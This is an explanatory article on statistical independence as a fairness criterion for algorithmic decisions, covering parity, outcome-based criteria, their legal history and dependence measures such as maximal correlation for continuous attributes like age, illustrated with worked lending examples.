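# Statistical independence as a fairness criterion, for groups and for continuous attributes

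## Fairness as independence between output and group

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated decisions treat people of different sexes, races or ages fairly. Banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and insurers to choose which claims to investigate. Under one of the simplest definitions, an algorithm is fair if its output is statistically independent of a characteristic such as sex. Knowing a person's sex then doesn't help in guessing the output, or vice versa. If the characteristic divides people into groups, anyone can check this by comparing rates across the groups. Researchers disagree about what should replace that comparison for characteristics that vary continuously, such as age and skin tone.

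### A lender and its applicants

Suppose a lender uses an algorithm to assess loan applicants. The algorithm turns information about each applicant, such as income and credit history, into an output, written Ŷ. The output can be a number, called a score, or a yes or no, called a decision. Lenders commonly get the decision from the score by approving everyone above a cut-off. The outcome, Y, is what the algorithm tries to predict, in this case whether the applicant would repay. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic on which outputs should not depend. United States law protects race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among others, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

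Suppose that 200 people from group a and 100 people from group b apply.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 80 | 20 |
| Would repay, refused | 40 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 20 | 5 |
| Would default, refused | 60 | 65 |
| All applicants | 200 | 100 |

The counts are hypothetical, and a real lender could not fill in the two rows for refused applicants, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid a loan. The base rate is the share of people with a positive outcome at a given value of the attribute. It is 60% (120 out of 200) in group a and 30% in group b.

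Gaps of this size occur in real records. In a blog post on statistical parity, Kun found that the base rate for earning a salary of at least $50,000 in a well-known census dataset was about 20 percentage points lower for women than for men.

### Statistical parity

A decision satisfies statistical parity, which many authors call demographic parity, when the approval rate is the same in both groups:

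P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The lender in the table approves 100 of 200 applicants from group a and 25 of 100 from group b, so the rates are 50% and 25% and parity fails. The gap is usually measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference is one rate minus the other, here 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and it is 0 under perfect parity. The ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, and it is 1 under perfect parity. Exact equality is rare in practice, so most users allow some slack ε and accept a difference of at most ε or a ratio of at least 1 − ε. For the ratio, ε is often 0.2, to match the four-fifths rule of US employment regulation (Carey and Wu, 2022, *The Fairness Field Guide*). With more than two groups, the Fairlearn library compares only the highest and lowest selection rates (Fairlearn, *Common fairness metrics*).

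The difference and the ratio between two groups' approval rates can disagree badly when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the difference is only 0.01, which looks harmless, but the ratio is 0.5. With rates of 51% and 50%, the difference is still 0.01 but the ratio is 0.98.

Independence can also be checked from output to group. Group b makes up a third of the applicants in the table but only a fifth of the approved ones (25 of 125), so approval is not independent of group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe statistical parity this way in *Fairness Through Awareness*: the people who receive any given decision have the same demographic make-up as the whole population.

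The lender could reach parity by approving 25 more people from group b, or by refusing 50 more from group a. It could even pick the extra 25 at random. The outcome Y does not appear in the formula, so parity puts no condition on which members of a group get the loans.

Independence is a stronger condition when the output is a score, because every range of scores must contain the same share of group a as of group b. If that holds, any single cut-off applied to everyone yields decisions that satisfy parity, as *Classification* points out, though separate cut-offs for the two groups may break it. Parity at one cut-off does not guarantee that the score is independent of group. Suppose half of group a scores 10 and the other half 90, while half of group b scores 40 and the other half 60. A lender with a cut-off of 50 approves half of each group, but with a cut-off of 70 the lender approves half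 of group a and nobody from group b.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The obvious remedy is to remove the group from the inputs. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, call this the traditional approach to discrimination in statistical models and say that current legal standards firmly encode it. It is also very easy to verify. Whether it produces parity depends on the remaining inputs. If these, taken together, are independent of the group, any output computed from them is too, but they seldom are.

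Suppose half of group a and a quarter of group b live in the north of the city, and the lender approves everyone in the north and nobody else. The algorithm never receives group membership as an input, yet the approval rates are 50% and 25%, as in the table. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, uses ZIP codes to make the same point about race. The example has a historical precedent in redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of color. Dwork and colleagues class redlining as discrimination through a "redundant encoding", meaning an input or combination of inputs that stands in for the attribute.

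Inputs that are each only weakly correlated with a person's group can together identify it with high accuracy. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan wrote *Classification*, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's sex by itself. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and each input follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing the group from one such input succeeds 54% of the time. If the inputs are independent of one another within each group, adding n of them together gives a total whose group averages are √n times as far apart, measured in standard deviations. The guess is then right 84% of the time with 100 inputs and 98% with 400. A browsing history can easily contain that many. Few people would suspect some other proxies, such as photographs of the retina,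 which the same chapter says reveal a person's sex with very high accuracy.

If the group helps to predict repayment in the lender's past data, and the lender deletes the group and retrains the algorithm, the new algorithm can draw the same information from the other inputs and produce nearly the same outputs. Without a record of the group, nobody can calculate the approval rates that parity compares. Ignoring the group can also lead to worse choices. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into engineering, while the majority steers its own into finance. An employer who looks for talent among finance students, and ignores which culture an applicant comes from, will hire the wrong people from the minority and may still satisfy parity.

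### Criteria that use the outcome

The lender might defend its table by pointing out that applicants from group a are twice as likely to repay. However, selection rates can also differ when base rates are equal. In an invented example of insurance fraud by Ruf and Detyniecki, a third of the claims are fraudulent for both men and women, but the algorithm flags 31% of the men's claims and 38% of the women's. The lender's defence still raises the question of whether a fairness criterion should take the outcome into account, as three well-known criteria do.

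Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed, holds when the lender approves the same share of those who would repay in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

In the table the shares are 80 of 120 and 20 of 30, two thirds in both cases, so the lender satisfies it.

Equalized odds, from the same paper, is independence of output and attribute given the outcome, which adds the corresponding condition for those who would default:

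P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender fails here because it approves 20 of the 80 defaulters in group a (25%) but only 5 of the 70 in group b (7%).

Sufficiency is independence of outcome and attribute given the output, so that the same output means the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in either group, at 80%, but refused applicants are not. Of those refused, 40 of 100 would have repaid in group a, compared with 10 of 75 in group b.

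The same decisions can therefore be fair by one criterion and unfair by another, and some of these conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ between groups.

### Where statistical parity came from

The comparison of selection rates is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade larger employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and hiring tests immediately came under public scrutiny. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the mathematical work this prompted. In 1971 Darlington stated four possible criteria for a fair test in terms of correlations. One, which Darlington called "starkly simple" and did not dwell on, required zero correlation between the test score and the demographic variable. This is weaker than independence, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.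 Two years later Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity. This research seems to have stopped soon after 1976, with no agreement on which criterion to prefer.

*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) traces the early use of statistical parity to a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which California's Fair Employment Practice Commission applied in 1971. In August 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), published a common standard, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the guidelines, as codified (EEOC, 2024), employers are to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, and a markedly lower selection rate for one group counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can answer that evidence by showing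 that the selection procedure validly predicts job performance. Unequal rates were thus a reason to look further, whereas defining fairness as parity makes them unfair in themselves. The EEOC now intends to drop its decades-old guidance, and a proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

American practice once came close to full independence between score and group. From 1981, the United States Employment Services converted test scores into percentile ranks within each person's own ethnic group, a method known as race-norming. A rank of 70 then meant "better than 70% of one's own group", so any common cut-off selected the same share of every group. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, the practice was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

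Computer scientists arrived at the subject through data mining. In 2008 Pedreshi and colleagues looked for discrimination with logical rules, an approach that Hardt and colleagues say does not relate easily to the statistical one. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy followed in 2009 with a version of parity. Dwork and colleagues gave the formal definition under the name "statistical parity". For any two groups and any set of possible outputs, they compare the probabilities that a member of each group receives an output from the set. Parity holds "up to bias ε" if these probabilities never differ by more than ε. The definition covers decisions and scores, including those from algorithms that decide partly at random. Dwork and colleagues did not consider parity an adequate definition of fairness, and their paper argues instead for a definition that requires an algorithm to treat similar individuals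 similarly.

### An attribute without groups

Every comparison so far has used groups defined in advance. The 1978 guidelines list their groups by name, but they do not apply to an employer's responsibilities under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. Age is harder to compare this way because it is continuous, so someone must first decide where to divide it into groups.

Suppose the lender wants its decisions to be independent of age, and has a date of birth for each of its 300 applicants. If their ages are spread evenly between 18 and 67, all but a handful will have a date of birth to themselves. The approval rate at almost every exact age is then the record of a single person, either 1 or 0. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest gives a difference of 1, and dividing them gives a ratio of 0, for practically any lender that approves some people and refuses others. Del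 Barrio and colleagues write parity for a general attribute as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1)

and allow A to be continuous, but the left-hand side is then no longer a share that anyone could count in a table. The lender can still sort its applicants into those under 40 and those over 40 and compare the two rates as before. Nothing about age, though, makes 40 a better place to cut than 35, and a different cut can give a different verdict on the same decisions.

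## The definition in terms of probability measures

Independence also has a general definition that needs no groups. It applies to age as well as sex, and to scores as well as decisions, because it works with sets of values instead of single ones. Its basic object is the probability measure, a rule that assigns every set of values a number between 0 and 1, assigns 1 to the set of all values, and adds up over sets that do not overlap. The law of a quantity is the probability measure that gives the chance of finding the quantity in each set. The law of age, for example, gives the chance that a random applicant is between 30 and 40, or under 25, or over 60. (Strictly, the theory leaves out some pathological sets that never arise in practice.)

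### From inputs to outputs

Let X stand for everything the algorithm receives about an applicant, and f for the algorithm itself, so that Ŷ = f(X). The law of X and the algorithm together fix the law of Ŷ. To find the chance that the output lands in some set B, collect all the inputs that the algorithm sends into B and look up the probability of that collection, written f⁻¹(B):

P(Ŷ ∈ B) = P(X ∈ f⁻¹(B))

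The law of Ŷ is called the push-forward of the law of X. For example, the lender that approves everyone in the north of the city approves 125 of the 300 applicants, because half of the 200 from group a and a quarter of the 100 from group b live there. The probability of "north" under the law of X is about 42%, so the probability of "approved" under the law of Ŷ is also about 42%. The definition also covers an algorithm that decides partly at random, if its random numbers count as inputs.

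The output and the attribute belong to the same applicant, so the pair (Ŷ, A) has a law too. This joint law gives the chance that the output lies in B while the attribute lies in C, for any two sets B and C. The separate laws of Ŷ and A do not determine it. An approval rate of 42% and a one-third share for group b are compatible with many different tables. One joint law is special, because it comes from simply multiplying the separate probabilities. It is called the product law, and independence means that the joint law is the product law:

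P(Ŷ ∈ B, A ∈ C) = P(Ŷ ∈ B) × P(A ∈ C), for all sets B and C

For the lender, the chance that an applicant is from group b and gets a loan is 25 in 300, or 8.3%. Independence fails because this differs from the product of the two separate probabilities, 41.7% times 33.3%, or 13.9%. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same comparison of joint law and product law, which engineers already used to find which inputs influence a complex computer model.

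### Equivalent forms

Independence amounts to parity between all groupings of the attribute at once. Suppose the product rule holds, and take any set of ages C with positive probability. Dividing both sides by P(A ∈ C) gives

P(Ŷ ∈ B | A ∈ C) = P(Ŷ ∈ B)

so people with ages in C receive each output at the overall rate, and any two such sets have parity with each other. The argument also runs backwards. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rate inside C and the rate outside it. If those two are equal, both must equal the overall rate, and multiplying by P(A ∈ C) restores the product rule. A lender whose decisions are independent of age therefore approves the same share of under-40s and over-40s, of people in their thirties and people in their sixties, and of people born in odd and even years.

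Statistical parity for two groups is the simplest case of this definition. If A takes only the values a and b, the only comparison is between a and b. If the output is yes or no, equal approval rates imply equal refusal rates, so it is enough to check B = {"yes"}. The definition then requires only that the two groups have equal approval rates.

When output and attribute are both numbers, it is enough to check the joint distribution function, which gives the chance that the output is at most t and the attribute at most a. Independence holds exactly when this function factorises:

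P(Ŷ ≤ t, A ≤ a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t) × P(A ≤ a), for all t and a

Far fewer sets appear here than in the definition, but they suffice. The overlap of "at most 30" and "at most 40" is another such set, and all the other sets can be built from these by taking complements and unions. The lecture notes *Measure-theoretic foundations II* prove a standard lemma that extends the product rule from a family like this to every set it generates. If people below and above every possible cut-off age have the same distribution of outputs, then every more elaborate age grouping also has parity, but parity at a single cut-off, such as 40, does not guarantee this.

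### Conditioning on an exact age

Independence can also take the form that del Barrio and colleagues use for a general attribute, in which the law of the output at a given age equals the overall law:

P(Ŷ ∈ B | A = a) = P(Ŷ ∈ B), for almost every a

The left-hand side needs a new definition because the elementary formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, which must be greater than zero, as Zitkovic (2013) stresses in *Conditional Expectation*. If ages are spread evenly from 18 to 67, about 2% of applicants are between their 40th and 41st birthdays, and about 0.005% have ages within a given one-day interval. The probability shrinks to zero with the interval, so the formula gives 0/0 at an exact age.

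Probability theory gets around this by defining the conditional probabilities for all ages together. They form a function h(a), and the only requirement is that its averages come out right. Averaged over people in their thirties, h must return the ordinary approval rate for people in their thirties, and likewise for every other set of ages C with positive probability:

∫ over C of h(a) dP_A(a) = P(Ŷ ∈ B, A ∈ C)

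Here P_A is the law of age, which weights each age by how common it is. Such a function always exists. If the output is a number, one can choose the functions for different sets B so that at almost every age they form a proper law, called the conditional law of the output. Zhou (2022, *Lecture 9*) also gives a more concrete reading for an attribute with a density, such as age. For almost every a, h(a) is the limit of ordinary rates in narrower and narrower bands around a. The approval rate at exactly 40 is then the limit of the rates for ages 39 to 41, 39.9 to 40.1, and so on.

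The choice of bands matters when more than one quantity could define them. For couples who apply jointly and are exactly the same age, the bands could narrow on the difference between the partners' ages or on the ratio. Partners within 1% of each other can be 0.8 years apart at 80 but only 0.2 years apart at 20, so the ratio gives more weight to older couples, however narrow the bands become. Zhou's example is two independent standard normal quantities (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that happen to be equal. The chance that they lie within 0.5 of zero works out at 52% if the bands narrow on the difference and 22% if they narrow on the ratio. A statement about exact values must therefore name the quantity A, although measuring age in days instead of years makes no difference.

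### What "almost every" leaves unsaid

"Almost every" means that the equality can fail on any set of ages with probability zero. The definition needs this exception because changing h at one age changes none of its averages, and the conditional probability is only unique up to such changes, as *Lecture notes for STAT 547C* explain. A lender could therefore refuse everybody at the exact instant they turn 40 and still satisfy independence. The exception is harmless in practice, because once the lender records age in whole years, "40" has a probability of 2%, and refusing everyone aged 40 breaks the criterion.

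A more important gap is that the definition doesn't cover people missing from the population. If nobody over 80 applies, those ages have probability zero, and independence puts no limit on how the algorithm would treat an applicant of 85. Among ages that do occur, "almost every" becomes "every" if the conditional law changes continuously with age.

The qualifier also affects how to measure unfairness. For groups, the worst case is a natural measure. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) shows that a worst-case measure can be infinite for a continuous attribute, even when the attribute and the output are jointly normal. The paper instead uses the probability that unfairness exceeds a chosen limit, which stays finite and is not affected by values that practically never occur.

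### Two examples

Two hypothetical algorithms are useful for comparing criteria. In both, A is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A can represent an applicant's rank by age, with the youngest at 0, the median at 0.5 and the oldest at 1. Ranking converts any continuous attribute to this scale without affecting independence.

**Example A** is a decision. The selection rate at age a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = 0.4 + 1.2(a − 0.5)²

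In Example A, the lender approves 70% of the youngest and the oldest applicants but only 40% of those in the middle, and 50% overall. This breaks independence. It also breaks mean parity, the condition that the average output is the same at every age, because the average of a yes-or-no output is the selection rate. However, the younger and older halves have exact parity, with 50% approved in each, and approval has zero correlation with age, which was all that Darlington's 1971 criterion required. If the applicants are instead split at a = 0.25, the lender approves 57.5% of those below the cut and 47.5% of those above.

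**Example B** is a score. At age a, its conditional law is normal with

mean 50 + 12a and standard deviation 5 + 6a

The youngest applicants average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the oldest average 62 with a standard deviation of 11. Example B therefore violates both mean parity and independence. Splitting the applicants at the median age reveals both violations, because the younger half averages 53 points and the older half 59. Subtracting 12a from everyone's score would restore mean parity but not independence, because the scores of older applicants would still be more spread out. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes that mean parity constrains only the mean of the score distribution.

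### Cut-offs applied later

A single cut-off preserves the independence of a score because the product rule covers every event about the score, including "the score is above 60". Anything else the lender computes from the score alone, such as a risk band or an interest rate, is independent too. *Lecture notes for STAT 547C* state the general result, that functions of independent quantities are independent. The lender can therefore choose its cut-off later, or change it every month, without checking independence again. This guarantee doesn't extend to decisions that use other inputs. If a loan officer weighs the score together with income, and income depends on age, the final decision may depend on age too.

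*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) calls independence of the score itself "strong demographic parity", to distinguish it from parity at one threshold. Example B shows that looking at a single threshold can be misleading. The table gives the share of applicants who score above each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Youngest (a = 0) | Median age (a = 0.5) | Oldest (a = 1) |
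|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 57.2% |

At a cut-off of 40, parity is perfect at every age, not just the three in the table, because the average score is always exactly two standard deviations (10 + 12a points) above the cut-off. An auditor who tested only the decisions at 40 would find nothing wrong. The lender could then raise its cut-off to 60 and approve almost none of the youngest applicants.

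Parity at every cut-off makes the score independent of the attribute. *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems* (Aswani and Olfat, 2019) shows this for two groups. If both groups have the same share of scores at or below every t, the joint distribution function factorises. The same reasoning works for age if parity holds at every cut-off and almost every age.

### Two attributes at once

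A decision can be independent of each of two attributes but not of the pair. Bénesse and colleagues use the product of two independent attributes as their example. Suppose younger women, older women, younger men and older men each make up a quarter of the applicants. Women and younger people are coded as +1, and men and older people as −1. A lender that approves whenever the product is +1 accepts all the younger women and older men, and nobody else.

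| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Older | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The decision is independent of sex and independent of age, but sex and age together determine it. The same can happen with continuous attributes. If two attributes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the score is the decimal part of their sum, then the score is uniformly distributed at every value of either attribute, but the two together determine it.

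The general definition covers this case without modification, because A can be a pair of attributes. The sets C then include "younger women", and requiring parity between all groupings rules out the lender's scheme. But someone has to decide to use the pair as A, and checking each attribute separately will not show that this is necessary.

### Distances between laws

Approval rates alone cannot grade a score's departure from independence, but distances between laws can. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws, μ and ν, give to the same set:

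TV(μ, ν) = sup over B of |μ(B) − ν(B)|

where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no set attains it. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, uses this definition for outputs with finitely many values. It ranges from 0 for identical laws to 1 for laws with no overlap. For a yes-or-no output it is the familiar difference between approval rates. The parity "up to bias ε" of Dwork and colleagues allows a total variation of at most ε. In Example B, the distance between the laws for the youngest and the oldest applicants is about 0.60. A cut-off of 57 nearly attains it, with 8% of the youngest and 68% of the oldest above the line.

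Total variation ignores how far apart the outputs are. If everyone in one group scores 50 and everyone in the other scores 50.1, it is 1, the same as if the second group scored 90. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the difference into account. It pairs off the values of two laws as economically as possible and measures how far apart the partners are. Such a pairing is called a coupling, a joint law with μ and ν as its separate laws. For p ≥ 1,

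W_p(μ, ν) = (the smallest average of |U − V|^p over all couplings)^(1/p)

where U follows μ and V follows ν. For scores, the best coupling pairs people of equal rank, the lowest with the lowest and the median with the median. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, write this in terms of quantile functions, where Q(u) is the score at rank u:

W_p(μ, ν)^p = ∫₀¹ |Q_μ(u) − Q_ν(u)|^p du

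W₁ is thus the average gap between people of equal rank, and W₂ is the root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight.

Suppose again that half of group a scores 10 and half 90, while half of group b scores 40 and half 60. Scores at equal ranks in the two groups always differ by 30 points, so W₁ is 30. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, W₁ equals the gap in approval rates averaged over all cut-offs. The scores here run from 0 to 100, so dividing W₁ by 100 gives the average gap, 0.30. The gap is 0.50 at cut-offs from 10 to 40 and from 60 to 90, and zero at cut-offs between 40 and 60.

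Both distances are zero exactly when the laws are the same, but otherwise they can rank algorithms differently. If one group always scores 50 and the other 50.1, W₁ is only 0.1. That small value is appropriate when a lender uses the score to set loan amounts, but badly misleading when the lender applies a cut-off of 50.05, because one group then gets every loan. Total variation is safer when a single cut-off decides everything. The two distances don't conflict for yes-or-no outputs, since W₁ is then the difference between the approval rates. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that its Wasserstein measure is equivalent to the parity gap in this case.

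Wasserstein distance is also more useful than total variation for comparing samples. Two finite samples of a continuous score usually share no values, so the total variation between them is 1 even if they come from the same distribution. Jiang and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance partly because it remains informative when distributions do not overlap.

For a continuous attribute, one can compare the conditional law at each age with the overall law and average the result over ages. With total variation, this average equals the distance between the joint law and the product law. In Example A it is about 0.077, although the selection rate differs by 0.30 between the median age and the extremes. One can also compare pairs of ages using W₂. For two normal laws, W₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in mean and in standard deviation, so in Example B the distance between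 ages a and b is √(12² + 6²) × |a − b|, or about 13.4 |a − b|. The distance is 13.4 points between the youngest and the oldest applicants, and 4.5 points on average between two applicants picked at random.

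## Requiring full independence from a continuous attribute

Some researchers require full independence even when the attribute is continuous. The output must then have the same conditional distribution at almost every age, which rules out both the dip in Example A and the widening spread in Example B. This is the most demanding of the proposed replacements for comparing groups. Its supporters argue that anything weaker leaves a dependence that can reappear later, or makes the verdict depend on an arbitrary choice of groups.

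Suppose the lender in Example B subtracts 12a from every score, which achieves only mean parity. The average is now 50 at every age, but a cut-off of 60 would approve 2% of the youngest applicants and 18% of the oldest. If the score were independent of age, approval rates would be the same at every age for any cut-off. Independence matters even more for systems that condense each applicant's data into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then train several classifiers on it. If the representation is independent of age, so is every classifier that uses nothing else, including those nobody has planned yet. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves an approximate version of this result, in which a limit on the mutual information (a measure of dependence defined below) between the representation and the attribute limits how far any later classifier can depart from parity.

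Full independence also removes the need to choose a cut-off in the attribute. A cut-off at 40 separates people aged 39 and 41 but groups people aged 41 and 67 together. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, wanted to protect people of mixed ethnicity and of differing financial status without such threshold effects. Whoever chooses the groups can also choose ones that hide a disparity. In Example A, a split at the median age shows perfect parity, yet the lender approves 42.5% of the middle half of applicants by age and 57.5% of the rest. Full independence requires equal approval rates under every grouping by age.

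Exact independence is too much to expect of a real algorithm, so supporters of this criterion need a dependence index, a number that measures how far two quantities are from independence. A computer must also be able to reduce this index while it trains the algorithm.

### Why ordinary correlation fails

The most familiar candidate is the Pearson correlation, the covariance of two quantities divided by both standard deviations:

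ρ(U, V) = Cov(U, V) / (σ_U σ_V)

It measures only how well a straight line describes the relationship. Let A be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let Ŷ = A². Then

Cov(A, A²) = E[A³] − E[A] E[A²] = 0

because positive and negative values of A cancel. The correlation is 0, although the attribute determines the output completely. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, use this example, and add that the rank correlations of Spearman and Kendall are also limited, because they look for relationships that rise or fall throughout. Both are 0 for the parabola too.

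U-shaped patterns are common with age. Car insurers, for instance, often charge their youngest and oldest drivers more. In Example A the correlation between decision and age is exactly 0, so a lender that trained its algorithm to avoid correlation would find nothing to correct. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) raises the same concern about earlier work that used Pearson correlation to enforce fairness.

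### Maximal correlation

The parabola has an easy fix. Square the attribute before calculating the correlation, and the result is 1. Maximal correlation generalises this by trying every transformation of both quantities and keeping the best result:

HGR(U, V) = sup over f and g of ρ(f(U), g(V))

Here f and g can be any functions for which the correlation exists. The initials stand for Hirschfeld, who introduced the idea in 1935, and for Gebelein and Rényi, who developed it in 1941 and 1959, according to *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020).

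Rényi's 1959 paper asked what any measure of dependence ought to satisfy, and listed seven requirements:

- It exists for any two quantities that are not constant.
- It is symmetric.
- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It is 0 exactly when the quantities are independent.
- It is 1 when either quantity determines the other.
- One-to-one transformations of either quantity leave it unchanged.
- For jointly normal quantities it equals |ρ|, the size of the ordinary correlation.

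Maximal correlation meets all seven requirements. The fourth is the important one for fairness, and half of it has a short proof. Let f(A) be 1 for ages in a set C and 0 elsewhere, and let g(Ŷ) be 1 for outputs in a set B and 0 elsewhere. If the maximal correlation is 0, f and g cannot be positively correlated. Replacing g by −g shows that they cannot be negatively correlated either. Their covariance is therefore 0, which means that P(A ∈ C, Ŷ ∈ B) = P(A ∈ C) P(Ŷ ∈ B). This holds for any B and C, so A and Ŷ are independent.

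The last requirement explains why ordinary correlation works well in much of statistics. When two quantities are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, transforming them cannot raise the correlation. But outputs and ages are seldom jointly normal. In the repaired version of Example B, score and age have a correlation of 0, but the distance of a score from 50 has a correlation of about 0.27 with age, so the maximal correlation is at least that high.

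A maximal correlation of 1 is easier to misread than one of 0, because a small group of applicants can produce it. Suppose the lender gives a score of 0 to the oldest 1% of applicants and to nobody else, and scores everyone else independently of age. Let f indicate whether an applicant is in the oldest 1%, and g whether the score is 0. Then f and g are always equal, so the maximal correlation is 1, even though age has no influence on differences in score among the other 99%.

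### The formula for decisions

For a yes-or-no decision, the search over transformations has an explicit solution. Any function of a two-valued quantity is a linear function of it, since a line can pass through any two points. Transforming Ŷ can therefore change only the sign of the correlation, which leaves only f to choose.

Write m(A) = E[Ŷ | A] for the selection rate at each age. Averaging the decisions within each age doesn't affect their covariance with a function of age, so

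Cov(f(A), Ŷ) = Cov(f(A), m(A))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of f(A) times that of m(A), with equality when f is m itself. The best transformation of age is thus the selection-rate curve. Dividing by the standard deviations of f(A) and Ŷ gives

HGR(Ŷ, A) = √( Var(E[Ŷ | A]) / Var(Ŷ) )

In Example A the selection rate is 0.4 + 1.2(a − 0.5)². When a is uniform between 0 and 1, (a − 0.5)² has variance 1/180, so the selection rate has variance 1.44/180 = 0.008. The decision has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The maximal correlation is √(0.008/0.25), or about 0.18.

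The square of this number is the share of the variance in decisions that age accounts for, here 3.2%. The share is small, even though the lender's approval rates run from 40% to 70% across ages, because decisions vary a great deal among people of the same age.

For two groups, the formula reduces to the parity gap with a correction for size. If a share q of applicants belongs to one group and the lender approves a share p overall,

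HGR = |gap| × √( q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) )

The lender that approves 50% of group a and 25% of group b has a maximal correlation of 0.24, close to its parity gap of 0.25.

### Singular values and the chi-square bound

Scores need a different method, because both transformations then matter. Witsenhausen found one in 1975 for quantities with finitely many values. It starts from a matrix Q that has a row for each value of U and a column for each value of V:

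Q(u, v) = P(u, v) / √( P(u) P(v) )

For the lender with two groups, the matrix is as follows.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.632 | 0.535 |
| Group b | 0.224 | 0.567 |

A function f on finitely many values is a list of numbers, one for each value. Multiplying each number by the square root of that value's probability gives a vector x, and doing the same for g gives a vector y. If f(U) and g(V) have mean 0 and variance 1, both vectors have length 1, and the correlation is xᵀQy. Maximal correlation is the largest value of xᵀQy under these conditions.

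Such problems can be solved in linear algebra with singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in its principal directions. The largest singular value of Q is always 1 and corresponds to constant functions, which the requirement of mean 0 excludes. Witsenhausen showed that the second largest is the maximal correlation. For the matrix above it is 0.239, which agrees with the formula for decisions. *Rényi Fair Inference* used Witsenhausen's result to train fair algorithms with discrete attributes.

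Calculating singular values at every step of training is awkward, but an upper bound is much simpler. The squares of all the entries of Q add up to the squares of all its singular values. Subtracting 1 removes the constant functions and leaves the chi-square divergence between the joint law and the product law:

χ²(U, V) = Σ P(u, v)² / (P(u) P(v)) − 1 = σ₂² + σ₃² + … ≥ HGR(U, V)²

For continuous quantities, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. An algorithm makes the two quantities fully independent exactly when it reduces the divergence to 0.

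How tight the bound is depends on the output. With a yes-or-no decision, there is only one singular value after the first, so χ² equals HGR². Both are 0.032 in Example A. For jointly normal quantities, the singular values are 1, |ρ|, ρ² and so on, and the squares of all but the first sum to χ² = ρ²/(1 − ρ²). When ρ = 0.1, χ² is 0.0101 and HGR² is 0.01, but when ρ = 0.9, χ² is 4.3 and HGR² is only 0.81. The bound is therefore accurate near independence, where fair training is supposed to end up, and poor far from it. If a continuous score is a one-to-one function of age, χ² is infinite.

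### A penalty for training

Mary and colleagues turned this bound into a penalty. An algorithm normally learns by reducing its average prediction error on past data. They add a second term, so that it minimises

prediction error + λ × χ²(Ŷ, A)

where λ sets the price of dependence. With λ = 0 the algorithm ignores fairness, and with a very large λ it gives up almost any accuracy for independence. The same construction handles equalized odds if the penalty applies separately at each value of the outcome.

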